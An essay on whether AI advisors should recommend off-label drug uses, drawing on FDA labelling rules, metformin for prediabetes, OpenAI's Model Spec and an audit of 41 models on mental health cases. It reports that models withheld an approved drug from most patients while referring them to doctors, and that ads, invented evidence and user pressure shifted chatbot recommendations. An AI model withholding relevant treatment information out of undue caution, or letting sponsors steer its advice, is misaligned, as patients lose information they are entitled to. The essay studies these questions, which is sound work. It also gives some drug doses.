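# Should AI advisors recommend options outside officially approved uses?

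## What official approval decides and what it leaves open

Regulators approve medicines for stated uses, and doctors often prescribe them for other uses as well. People now also ask AI advisors, usually chatbots built on a language model, what to do about medical problems. Suppose an American adult with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes) asks one how to avoid diabetes. Metformin, an inexpensive diabetes drug, lowered the risk by about 30% in clinical trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved it for that purpose. The advisor can propose metformin, mention it without proposing it, send the person to a doctor, or leave the drug out.

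Some 98 million US adults have prediabetes and could ask this question, but few of them get metformin. In *Metformin Prescription Orders among Patients with Prediabetes in a National Network*, Khan, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 53,666 patients with prediabetes at clinics in poorer US communities. Only 6.1% received a metformin prescription within five years. American Diabetes Association guidelines favour metformin especially for people under 60 and those with a body mass index of 35 or more, but even among patients with a body mass index that high, only 9.2% received a prescription. The paper's list of barriers to prescribing begins with the lack of official approval for this use.

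In Britain the same use is on the label, the regulator-approved document that states what a drug or device is for, for whom, and at what dose. A use stated there is an approved use. In 2017 the UK regulator authorised Merck's slow-release metformin for people at high risk of type 2 diabetes (Merck, 2017). The current label, in emc's *Glucophage SR 500mg, 750mg and 1000mg prolonged release tablets*, limits this use to overweight adults who are still progressing towards diabetes after three to six months of intensive lifestyle change. It cites the Diabetes Prevention Program, a randomised trial with 3,234 participants, in which metformin reduced the risk of diabetes by 31% compared with placebo and an intensive lifestyle programme reduced it by 58%. Khan and colleagues cite the same trial, which was American. The US label, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride (metformin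 hydrochloride tablet)*, gives type 2 diabetes as the drug's only use. Metformin for an American with prediabetes is therefore off-label, which means that an approved product is used for a condition, patient group, dose or route that its label does not state.

### How a use gets onto a US label

A company has to start the approval process for a new drug by submitting clinical data, which must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, and that a safe drug may still have serious side effects. The judgment therefore does not carry over from one use to another. For example, a toxic chemotherapy drug can be safe in this sense for treating a lethal cancer but unsafe for treating a rash.

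To add a use to a marketed drug, the company files a supplemental application with data on that use. The data must meet the legal test of "substantial evidence", which FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026) describes as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions on the label. One good trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

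If the FDA agrees, the use is added to the label's list of indications. The labelling rule for older drugs, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), requires substantial evidence for every indication on that list unless the agency waives the requirement. It also forbids the rest of the label from suggesting any use that isn't listed. A US label therefore has no intermediate category for unapproved uses that are promising, probable, or standard practice among specialists.

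Approved uses vary in how well they are proven, and some have weaker evidence than unapproved ones. In March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin, a drug that doctors use to reduce the toxic effects of some chemotherapy, for a rare genetic disorder of folate transport to the brain. The FDA relied on a systematic review of published literature, including case reports, and on data about the drug's mechanism. Metformin remains off-label for prediabetes, although a large randomised trial supports that use. The standards differed partly because a very rare disease seldom has enough patients for a large trial. Helen Tager-Flusberg, an autism researcher at Boston University, also said in Scientific American's *FDA declines to approve drug touted by Trump* that the rationale for treating this rare disorder with leucovorin was strong.

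### Why a use may be missing

Sometimes researchers have tested an unapproved use and found that it failed. The FDA warns that many treatments doctors had widely accepted later proved unsafe, ineffective or both. Its examples include the newer antipsychotics, which are generally approved for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but which doctors commonly gave for behaviour problems. Under the labelling rule, when a use is common but most of the evidence goes against it, the FDA may require the label to state that evidence of effectiveness is lacking. The agency doesn't have to require this, so readers cannot count on finding the warning.

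Other uses are unapproved because nobody has properly tested them. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes drugs that companies tested in adults and doctors now give to children, and drugs tested for eight weeks that patients then take for years. For such uses, nobody has properly established whether the drug works, worked out the right dose for the new group, or systematically counted the side effects.

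Some uses are supported by good trials, but no company has applied to add them to the label, mostly for commercial reasons. When a drug's patents expire, several manufacturers sell the same molecule at a low price. A company that paid for a new application would bear the cost alone, while its competitors shared the benefit. Snow and Richardson (2026), two lawyers who write about the FDA, conclude in *Old Drugs, New Tricks* that for such drugs the usual route to a wider label "simply is not worth it". In some cases the original brand has left the market. Bodie adds that once doctors have taken up a use on their own, a manufacturer has less reason to pay for the trials needed to get it approved. Woodcock, Boyer and Williams write in *FDA should take a more active role in updating drug labels* that even well-supported new uses of generic drugs rarely reach the label.

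In May 2026 the FDA asked the public to propose new uses for old drugs, particularly where data could support approval but companies had little commercial incentive to seek it. The agency also has some ways to get labels updated when manufacturers don't seek the changes themselves. Since 2021 it has been able to require changes to certain generic labels after the original product has left the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. It also runs Project Renewal, which reviews the literature on older cancer drugs and works with companies to update their labels, and which had updated three labels by May 2026.

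The reason metformin isn't approved for prediabetes in the US seems to be commercial. The drug is cheap, the trials are favourable, and a manufacturer obtained approval for this use in another country. But nobody could work this out from the US label, where a use that failed can look the same as one that nobody tested or nobody paid to register.

### Evidence, lawfulness and fit

An advisor has to consider separately whether there is good evidence for a use, whether the use is lawful, and whether it suits the person being advised. Approval tends to merge these questions.

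Approval creates a strong presumption that the evidence supports a use, because a regulator has examined the data. Without approval, that question remains open, and other bodies examine some uses that the FDA has not. Specialist societies publish guidelines, and reference works called compendia list off-label uses beside approved ones. Bodie notes that US law draws on compendia in defining which uses Medicare, the public insurer for older people, may cover.

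Lawfulness depends largely on who is acting. The FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while the states regulate doctors and pharmacists. Once a drug is on the market, a doctor may generally prescribe it for an unapproved use that the doctor judges medically appropriate. Bodie cites estimates that between 12% and 38% of prescriptions from doctors' offices are for unapproved uses. The doctor must still meet malpractice law's standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional in the same field would do. The manufacturer has much less freedom because the law restricts off-label promotion, which is marketing by a product's maker, or on the maker's behalf, for a use not on the label.

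Approval for a use doesn't settle whether a drug suits a particular person. The British metformin label advises against starting the drug for diabetes prevention in people aged 75 or over, because evidence that it helps them is lacking. The patients who benefited most in the trial were under 45, had a body mass index of at least 35, or had particular blood results or a history of diabetes in pregnancy. The lifestyle programme's advantage over metformin was larger in older people. Under the same label, a British doctor might therefore recommend exercise to a sedentary 70-year-old and metformin to a heavy 40-year-old.

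A contraindicated use is one that the label warns against, and the US rule reserves the term for situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Metformin, for example, is contraindicated in patients with severe kidney failure because the drug can accumulate and cause lactic acidosis, a rare but dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. People loosely describe both contraindicated uses and uses that the label omits as "outside the label", but the two are very different. An unapproved product has no label to depart from, because the regulator in question has not approved it for any use.

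| Case | Example | Label | Evidence | May a US doctor prescribe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Metformin for type 2 diabetes | Lists the use | Sufficient in the FDA's judgment | Yes |
| Well-supported off-label use | Metformin for prediabetes | Omits the use | Randomised trials; specialist guidelines | Generally yes |
| Speculative off-label use | Leucovorin for autism | Omits the use | Some studies; insufficient in the FDA's judgment | Generally yes |
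| Contraindicated use | Metformin in severe kidney failure | Warns against the use | Points to more harm than benefit | The label alone does not forbid it, but the doctor would need an exceptional reason |
| Unapproved product | An experimental drug still in trials | None | Varies; often little in humans | Mainly within a trial or a special access programme |

The table lists leucovorin as a speculative drug, though it also has approved uses. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *What is leucovorin?* notes that researchers have studied it in autistic children who carry certain antibodies, and that the FDA found the evidence for autism insufficient the same month it approved the drug for the folate disorder. A parent may hear that "the FDA approved leucovorin," which is true, but that approval was not for autism.

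Uses also move between the rows. In Britain, metformin for prevention moves up one row for certain patients. Treatment of the folate disorder moved up in March 2026 because the agency had reviewed old papers, although the drug was no more effective than before.

### Who may give the advice

All five rows concern products, but licensing law concerns people. Unlicensed practice means giving a service, such as medical or legal advice, without the licence that the law requires, regardless of how good the advice is. So whether an AI advisor may tell someone to consider metformin is a separate question from whether metformin works.

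The question is also unsettled. Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?* reports that in July 2026 a former pastor from Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over what the complaint calls the "unauthorized practice of medicine". Athni (2026) raises the concern that an expressive, personalised conversation may create an illusion of expertise even without invented credentials. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, draws a possible model from how clinicians treat patients who use illegal drugs, where professional standards permit counselling but not prescribing.

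The distinction between recommending a drug and supplying it suits prescription drugs fairly well. If an AI advisor recommends metformin, the patient still needs a prescription from a doctor, who can check their kidneys first. That protection disappears when the person can buy the product without a prescription or already has some at home.

### Recommending, mentioning and withholding

Much of the dispute depends on whether the advisor recommends an option, mentions it, or withholds it. To recommend an option is to propose it for this person, as in "Given your age and weight, metformin is worth raising with your doctor." To mention it is to name it without proposing it, as in "Some doctors prescribe metformin for prediabetes, though the FDA has not approved that use." To withhold it is to leave it out though it is relevant, for instance by answering a question about prediabetes with diet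 and exercise alone. An advisor can add a referral to a professional in any of these cases, but a referral that doesn't name the drug still withholds it.

In practice, it can be hard to tell mentioning an option from recommending it. An option that comes first in a list, with three sentences on its benefits, reads as a recommendation whatever verb introduces it. Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, built a program at Amazon that searches a chatbot's answer for diseases missing from a drug's label, then uses a language model to judge whether the answer recommends the drug for them. An answer that only mentions such a use should pass that test. But the paper's broader aim is for models to "strictly adhere to product labels", which, read plainly, would rule out the mention too.

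Lopez-Martinez argues that AI advisors should keep to approved uses, because nobody has adequately vetted the others and a chatbot can repeat a mistake to millions of people. The opposing view is that an advisor should recommend whatever the evidence best supports for the person asking, and say clearly when the use is off-label. A middle position is that the answer should depend on the strength of the evidence, the harm a mistake could do, and whether the user presents as a clinician, a caregiver or the patient.

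## What developers instruct and what AI systems do

OpenAI's published rules for its models have addressed licensing and harm in medical advice, but not whether a use is officially approved. In 2026 researchers tested 41 models on mental health cases. The models named off-label drugs far more often to clinicians than to patients, and nearly always attached conditions.

### OpenAI's rules on medical advice

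The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version had a section headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which covered legal, medical and financial questions (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, the model should inform the user but leave "definitive advice" to a licensed professional where a professional would be the better source. It should also briefly note that it is not a professional, suggest qualified help, or do both.

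In the medical example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. An acceptable answer explains that the usual cause is orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and that dehydration and certain medications can bring it on. It also suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. The unacceptable answer, "You have orthostatic hypotension," names the same condition but presents it as a diagnosis.

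The financial example illustrates the opposite mistake. A user asks whether to buy a company's stock, and the model replies that it can't say because it isn't a licensed adviser. OpenAI marks that reply as a violation too. In the acceptable answer, the model declines to give direct advice but points out that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, and offers to set out the case for and against the purchase.

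Under this rule, the model could have told the American with prediabetes that some doctors prescribe metformin, given the trial results and warned about kidney disease, but it could not have said "You should take metformin". The same would have been true for a person with type 2 diabetes, for whom the drug is approved, because the rule limited how definite the advice could be regardless of whether the drug was approved for the patient's condition. The rule plainly allowed the model to mention an off-label drug, but the examples don't make clear whether it allowed "metformin is worth raising with your doctor", which is a recommendation but hardly a definitive one.

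OpenAI was stricter about mental health, where it instructed the model to avoid giving diagnoses or "recommending specific treatments or medication". On a plain reading, that covered an approved antidepressant as well as an off-label one.

Neither rule was absolute. OpenAI ranks its instructions by who may override them. Developers could override the default rule on regulated advice but users could not, so a company building a hospital tool on OpenAI's models could have switched it off. Users could override the mental health rule with an explicit instruction, and a patient who asked outright for medication options had arguably given one.

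Other parts of the 2025 text favoured telling users more. On factual questions, the model was to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support", and metformin for prediabetes has stronger support than many approved uses. OpenAI also listed "concealment of relevant facts" among the ways a model might steer a user towards its own agenda. Leaving out a drug from caution doesn't obviously serve such an agenda, so this rule didn't forbid it, but none of these passages restricted the model to telling users about approved uses.

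OpenAI has updated the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and reorganises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Facilitating human agency means helping people make and carry out their own informed decisions. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms".

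That last phrase could matter for off-label advice. Medicine's professional norms accept off-label prescribing, so a model that follows them has no reason to limit its advice to approved uses. But those norms also expect a doctor to know the patient's history and check for contraindications first, which a chatbot often cannot do.

The practical effect of OpenAI's Model Spec update may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He does quote one new passage that bears on withholding information. In it, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism, and that it should instead raise overlooked consequences and let the person choose. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. In medicine, the same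 reasoning would favour telling a patient about a relevant drug and its risks over silently deciding that the patient is better off not knowing.

### Usage policies and other developers

OpenAI also has usage policies, which govern what people may do with its products. In late 2025 a rumour spread on LinkedIn that these policies now barred ChatGPT from giving medical or legal advice. OpenAI denied it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, the company had merged its policies into one set on 29 October 2025, and the line about advice that "requires a license" had appeared in earlier versions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand medical and legal topics.

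The rumour confused a rule for users with a rule for the model. A clause about licensed advice can make a clinic responsible for involving a doctor when it uses ChatGPT with patients, without requiring ChatGPT to refuse a patient's question. Such a clause also concerns who gives the advice, so it applies equally to a person without a medical licence whether their tailored advice is about an approved drug or an off-label one.

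Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, restrict medical advice in their usage policies, according to *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which also notes that companies remind users not to rely on chatbots for medical or other high-stakes decisions. Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. An approach built on character leaves more of a case like metformin to the model's own judgment, so the answer is harder to predict from the document.

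Even detailed rules don't reliably predict how an AI system will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation that users bring. Finding out how AI advisors handle off-label options therefore requires asking them about such cases.

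### How the audit worked

Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 short mental health cases and gave them to 41 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies. Seventeen cases described conditions for which treatment would be reasonable, such as depression, panic disorder and anorexia. The other two were controls that described a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier and a person under ordinary stress.

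Each case came in three versions with the same clinical facts. A clinician described a patient in the clipped style of a medical chart, a caregiver described a relative in plain English, and a patient typed quickly with spelling mistakes. Each version ended with one of five questions. The open question asked what the model would recommend. The others asked whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. The researchers sent each of the resulting 285 prompts to every model three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

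Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read all the answers and listed every mention of a treatment or resource, 494,328 in total. For each mention, it recorded whether the answer recommended the option, advised against it, mentioned it neutrally, or recommended it for one purpose and discouraged it for another. Eight members of the research team then checked 200 of the answers, with two people coding each. Their agreement on whether an answer advised against an option was 0.84 with one another and 0.83 with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They found that the model had listed about 98% of the options named, though that figure is probably a little high because the coding screen made it easier to confirm a listed option than to add a missing one.

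The audit counts an option as recommended unless the answer advised against it. The researchers chose this broad definition because a person who asks for options may take a mere mention as an endorsement. The rates below therefore include neutral and mixed mentions, which made up 4.3% and 1.6% of all mentions, compared with 85.3% for outright recommendations.

In a separate exercise, 29 of the models rated long lists of options for the same cases, including 139 psychiatric drugs. They rated how suitable each option was as a first choice, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). These ratings help separate drugs that a model omits because it rates them as unsuitable from those it omits despite rating them as suitable. The models generally recommended options they rated well. Of the 621 options that appeared in at least 5% of the relevant answers, 537 had an average rating above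 zero.

The researchers sent the models a single message through the developers' programming interfaces, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to its product). ChatGPT and similar products add such instructions, along with safety filters, memory and often web search, so their users may get different answers. Medical products may differ further. According to release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI began offering healthcare configurations of its models to outside developers in November 2026. These configurations can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find.

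### An approved drug that patients seldom hear about

Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant sold as Vyvanse, is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question about a patient with this disorder, models named the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers, and 18% of answers to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models named it in all three answers to clinicians and in none of the three to patients. Only four models told all three groups about it: Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

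So approval did not ensure that patients heard about a drug. One possible explanation is that clinicians named the diagnosis for all 17 conditions, while caregivers named it for six and patients for seven. A model might reasonably be cautious about suggesting a stimulant to someone who only describes a habit of binge eating.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the ratings. Twenty of the rated models never named lisdexamfetamine to patients who asked the open question. Yet when the same models saw the patient's description beside a list of drugs, they rated lisdexamfetamine a good first choice, giving it an average of +2.2, slightly more than the +2.0 they gave it for the clinician's description. The list may have cued a drug that the models would otherwise have missed, but they usually named it without a list when a clinician asked.

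Such caution can be justified. The models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. The drug carries significant risks for people with these conditions, who may also describe losing control of their eating. Flathers and colleagues gave the models fairly clear cases and did not test whether the models could tell these disorders apart.

The content of the advice also differed by role. When AI systems mentioned the drug, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 answers to clinicians, but in only 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers. In 191 of those 265 answers, they referred the person to a prescriber instead.

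OpenAI's 2025 Spec discouraged recommending specific medication in mental health discussions, yet GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were among the few models that named the drug to patients who hadn't asked about medication. The patients had asked what the model would recommend, which might count as overriding the default. Even so, a reader of the rule would probably have expected these models to be among the least likely to name it.

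### The difference a direct question makes

Patients got very different answers when they asked specifically about medication. In response to such questions, the models named lisdexamfetamine in 79% of answers to patients, 83% to caregivers and 91% to clinicians, and never advised against it. Patients who already suspected that a drug might help could find out about it by asking, so those who didn't know that drug treatment existed were the most likely to miss it.

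Specific questions also brought out options that the models rated as poor first choices. Among options that appeared at least 5% of the time, only 8 of 239 had an average rating below zero in answers to the open question, compared with 136 of 777 in answers to the four specific questions. More than half of those 136 were procedures. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, is an extreme example. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), models named it in 13% of answers to the open question and 95% of answers about procedures, though they rated it −1.8 as a first choice. The wording may explain part of the increase, because the patient's and caregiver's questions about procedures gave brain stimulation as an example.

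Most of these answers explained when the option would be appropriate. Of the 408 that mentioned deep brain stimulation for OCD, 382 reserved it for people whose illness had not responded to other treatment. For generalised anxiety, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two of them warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice. The two exceptions came from older models.

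Answers in the control cases also depended on how the question was worded. For ordinary stress, models named an average of 1.6 options when asked the open question, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. But when the question was about apps, 84% of answers recommended Headspace, a commercial meditation app. An advisor that rarely suggests a treatment in response to an open question may still recommend one when the user asks about a particular category.

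### Off-label drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder

The audit's clearest evidence on off-label advice concerns aripiprazole and risperidone in OCD. Doctors add these newer antipsychotics off-label when a standard antidepressant has helped only partly.

Across the open question and the medication question, the models named aripiprazole in 85% of answers to clinicians and risperidone in 83%, but they named the drugs in only 13% to 19% of answers to patients and caregivers. Lopez-Martinez's label-checking program would probably flag many of the answers to clinicians.

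Of the 293 answers that mentioned either drug, 291 presented it as an addition to another drug or as a treatment for people who had responded only partly to one. Clinicians received more detail, for example that risperidone at 0.5 to 2 mg "has the best evidence". One answer to a lay user was that "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic". The answers gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and 4 of 82 to lay users.

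The 18% of patients who heard about lisdexamfetamine comes from the open question alone, while the 13% to 19% for the OCD drugs also includes the question about medication. The similarity between these figures therefore doesn't show that models withhold by role and ignore approval. Averaging the two questions for lisdexamfetamine as well gives a fairer comparison.

| Drug and condition | US status | Named to clinicians | Named to patients and caregivers | Average rating as a first choice |
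|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine for binge-eating disorder | Approved | About 92% | About 54% | Clearly positive |
| Aripiprazole for OCD | Off-label | 85% | 13–19% | −0.3 |
| Risperidone for OCD | Off-label | 83% | 13–19% | −0.4 |

The gap between clinicians and lay users was at least 64 percentage points for each of the two off-label drugs, compared with about 38 for the approved one. A larger gap for off-label drugs is what one would expect if models were more reluctant to mention them to the public.

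One would also expect this result if approval made no difference. Lisdexamfetamine is a reasonable first drug for binge eating, whereas the antipsychotics are added when a first treatment hasn't worked well enough, and most of the cases included no treatment history. The models rated sertraline and fluvoxamine, two standard antidepressants, at +3.0 and +2.9 for the same OCD case. A model simplifying its answer for a patient would naturally keep those and drop the second-line drugs, regardless of approval. The audit is therefore good evidence that a user's role affects what models disclose, but it doesn't establish whether approval has an effect of its own.

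A better test would hold the drug, the evidence and the place in treatment constant and vary only the approval. Metformin for prediabetes nearly meets these conditions, because its approval differs between Britain and the US. Researchers could give a model the same patient case set in Leeds and in Ohio, and count how often it named the drug in each. National guidelines also differ, so the comparison would not fully isolate the effect of approval, but it would remove the difference between first-line and second-line drugs that makes the psychiatric figures hard to interpret.

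### How often answers mention approval

Approval comes up fairly often in the models' answers. Flathers and colleagues searched all 35,055 answers for the names of regulators and professional bodies. The FDA appeared in 19.9% of answers, including 30% of those about medication and 45% of those about procedures. The word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared" about nine times in ten. The term "off-label" appeared in 11% of all answers and 27% of those about medication.

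More than a quarter of answers about medication told the user that a drug use was off-label. These figures come from a word search, which cannot show whether the model applied the term to the right drug, or how many other off-label uses it mentioned without labeling them. A list that labels one drug as off-label and leaves another unmarked could mislead more than a list with no labels, because a reader may assume the unmarked drug is approved.

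Fewer than 0.1% of answers mentioned any other national regulator. The researchers sent every question in American English from US accounts and named no country, so it was reasonable for the models to answer as if the user were American. If they answer people elsewhere the same way, some of their statements about approval will be wrong. A British patient who qualifies for metformin under the UK label could be told that the use is off-label.

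Answers mentioned guideline bodies less often than the FDA, though a guideline is often a better source on whether an off-label use is accepted. About 3% of answers mentioned Britain's NICE, which issues national treatment guidelines, and about 3% included the initials of the American Psychiatric Association. Answers about therapy, which usually involves no product to approve, relied on general terms of praise. Forty-seven per cent called an option "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard".

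Lay users also saw more brand names. When models named aripiprazole, they used the brand name Abilify in 13% of answers to clinicians and 37% of answers to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, a third of mentions in answers to lay users gave only the brand name, Vyvanse. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected marketing in the training data or the words patients tend to use. Companies face limits on off-label promotion, but a chatbot that names the brand can give the product similar exposure without the company saying anything.

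### Referrals and disclaimers

By the judging model's count, 95% of answers to patients and caregivers advised consulting a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. All 41 models gave this advice less often to clinicians, but the difference varied greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 18% of answers to clinicians and 86% of answers to patients, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 93% and 94%.

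The rates for advice to see a doctor are less certain than those for drugs. Human coders found such advice in 74% of the answers they checked, and the judging model found it in 85%. The coders also often disagreed with one another, perhaps because an answer can mention a doctor in passing without really advising the user to see one.

Disclaimers that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice, were much rarer, appearing in 11% of answers. They were most common in answers about medication, at 21%. Twenty-one of the models used them in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never gave patients one, but it referred them to a professional in nearly every answer. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 rule, which a referral alone could satisfy.

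A referral protects a patient from acting on bad advice. But models consistently referred lay users to professionals and named lisdexamfetamine to few of them unprompted, so most patients who described binge eating were probably referred to a doctor without being told about the approved drug. Whether they hear of it then depends on the doctor. For metformin in prediabetes, relying on the doctor is a weak safeguard, because few of the patients in Khan and colleagues' study received a prescription.

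## The case for keeping AI advice within approved uses

Some researchers want to leave off-label decisions entirely to doctors because, although doctors overlook useful drugs, they can examine a patient and are accountable for what they prescribe. These researchers think an AI advisor should recommend a drug or device only for the uses on its label, and refer the person to a professional for anything else. Lopez-Martinez wrote in 2024 that promoting a product for any other use is "unsafe and illegal, and ought to be avoided". The safety argument doesn't depend on whether promotion law applies to AI developers.

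### What a regulator can check

Patients can't repeat the FDA's review of the evidence for a drug. They can tell whether they feel better, but they might have felt better without the drug. A language model can draw on far more papers than any doctor has read, but it depends on what researchers chose to publish, and it can't check the papers against the trial records.

Agreement among doctors is a poor substitute for the review required for official approval. Some widely accepted treatments later failed, and a model trained on what doctors wrote before then would probably have recommended them.

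*Ethical considerations in AI for child health* associates off-label use with more uncertainty about whether a drug works and a higher risk of side effects. But it also explains that fewer medicines are approved for children, partly because the law restricts trials in children, so doctors often prescribe off-label to them. An AI advisor that recommended only approved uses would therefore have few options to offer many parents.

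The argument from approval is also weaker when the regulator relied on evidence anyone can read. An AI system could have reviewed the same published literature on leucovorin for the folate disorder. A use can also be missing from a label for commercial reasons, so its absence from the label is only weak evidence against the use. The strength of that evidence depends on how patients fare on off-label treatment.

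### One mistake, many patients

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to a medical journal editorial excerpted in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug can harm only their own patients, and a pharmacist or colleague may notice the mistake. If ChatGPT gave the same mistaken recommendation to one in 10,000 of those users, 23,000 people would receive it every week. Patients who doubt their doctor can ask another with different training and experience, but asking the same model again provides little independent check.

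Few cases of harm have reached regulators so far. Between 2024 and 2026, France's medicines agency, ANSM, counted eight reports of people who suffered ill effects after following an AI system's advice about medicines, including one who went to hospital (Loupia, 2026, *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*; What's Up Doc, 2026, *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments*). The true number may be much higher, according to Jonniaux (2026), in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*. Patients don't always report side effects, and those who do may not mention a chatbot.

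The French cases included overdoses of paracetamol and migraine drugs. A rule that enforced the whole label would cover these dosing errors, but a rule that applied only to the conditions a drug is approved to treat would not. ANSM advises checking every chatbot answer against the package leaflet or with a health professional.

Scale also multiplies the harm from omissions, since an advisor that never mentions metformin omits it for everyone with prediabetes who asks. A developer can correct a model for all its users at once, which nobody can do for the medical profession. A defender of the rule can answer that an omission leaves patients no worse off than before they asked, while a bad recommendation can injure them. That is true of people who go on to see a doctor who knows the options, but less true of those who conclude from the omission that no drug exists.

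### Who can influence the answer

An advisor that considers off-label uses needs information from outside the label. Lopez-Martinez suggests that the largest source of data on these uses is social media, including patient forums, combined with journal articles. Models learn from this material in training or find it through search. The advisor has to distinguish anecdotes from good evidence, such as the trial of metformin for preventing diabetes, and sellers have good reason to make that difficult.

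Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of chatbot advice about stem cells. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues gave six chatbots 540 queries, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments. More than a sixth of those commercial links went to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism, which the researchers hadn't asked about. They think the clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches.

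The researchers counted links, so their figures don't show how often the chatbots recommended the treatments. Businesses selling treatments made up 53% of the sources from Meta's Llama, but only 24% from ChatGPT, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. Developers can evidently greatly reduce the use of commercial sources without confining their models to approved uses.

Even clearly labelled advertising can influence a model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a real drug advertisement placed just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Only 29.9% of the subset of written answers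 that the researchers examined mentioned the advertisement.

This experiment supports the label-only position less than it first seems to. Much of the shift was between clinically appropriate treatments, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. A label-only rule wouldn't stop an advertiser from steering patients between two drugs approved for the same condition, but it would limit the range of treatments the advertiser could steer them toward.

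Sellers can also invent evidence. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that in direct comparisons, AI models reliably recommended products with made-up claims of clinical evidence over an established brand. Brands that avoided such language received no recommendations once their competitors used it, which gave companies a strong incentive to join in. A product's maker can't add a new use to an FDA label in this way.

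Users can sometimes protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short added request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in all 12 models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. But the people who most need this protection probably don't know to ask for it.

Users can also pressure a model to change its advice, while an approved label stays the same however often they ask. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that the same chatbot often gave different remedies when researchers repeated identical information, and that one chatbot routinely reversed its recommendation when they pressed it about alternatives. Homeopathy is an extreme case, since a model has no sound evidence for preferring one remedy to another. But the mental health audit found a similar effect with real treatments, where models were far more likely to name deep brain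 stimulation when asked about procedures.

### A rule that outsiders can audit

Anyone can check a US drug label to see whether it lists the use a chatbot recommended, but judging whether an off-label recommendation was good is much harder. Flathers and colleagues designed their audit of 41 models without an answer key because experts disagree about which treatments suit a given case. They could report how often models named aripiprazole for OCD, but not how often it was the right recommendation.

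A model's advice can also change over time. Flathers and colleagues could fix the exact version of only five of the 41 models, and developers can update some of the others without notice. Flathers and colleagues also cite research in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted without any change to the model or its instructions. A regulator who approved of a model's judgment in March would have little assurance about it in June. Under a label-only rule, the regulator could rerun the same test and count the violations.

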